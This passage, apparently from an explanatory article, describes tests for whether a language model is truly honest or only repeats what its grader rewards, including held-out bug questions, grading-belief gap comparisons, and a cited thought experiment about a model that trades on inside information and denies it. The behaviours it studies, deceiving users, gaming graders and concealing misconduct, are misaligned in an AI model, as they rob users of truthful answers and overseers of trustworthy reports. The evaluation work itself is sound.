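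3. Test on situations unlike the training data, and keep at least one set that nobody uses to choose that data. Some of the questions should be ones that the training grader would get wrong but that experts can settle with more time, such as whether a program contains a well-hidden bug. An honest model will disagree with the grader there if it spots the bug, while an evaluation simulator will repeat the grader's mistake. A wrong answer may also mean that the model missed the bug, so developers need to check separately that it can find such bugs. And passing these tests doesn't rule out failures in situations nobody thought to try.

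4. Compare behavior under different beliefs about grading, ideally at several points in training. A growing gap is a warning even if every honesty score is rising. This test requires the ability to fine-tune the model, which many outside evaluators don't have. It also measures dependence on the grader, not honesty itself. A model that ignored graders completely and lied to please its users would have no gap at all.

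The results are most useful together. If a model does well on the first three tests but has a large gap on the fourth, its honesty probably depends on expecting a grader to reward it. More training on honesty examples might only teach it more about what graders reward. If the gap is small and the model still lies under pressure, the developer should look for another cause, such as training that taught it to obey instructions to deceive. Confessions may offer clues, though a reward-seeking model could also write those to satisfy its grader.

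Developers also can't infer from a single false statement that a model aims to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, with no aim of deceiving anyone. He suggests testing for such an aim in a real model by comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that happened protects the profits, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If the model favors only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone influences what it says. He also recommends comparing the probabilities the model gives to the true and false reports, because random sampling sometimes picks a false answer to which the model gave a low probability.
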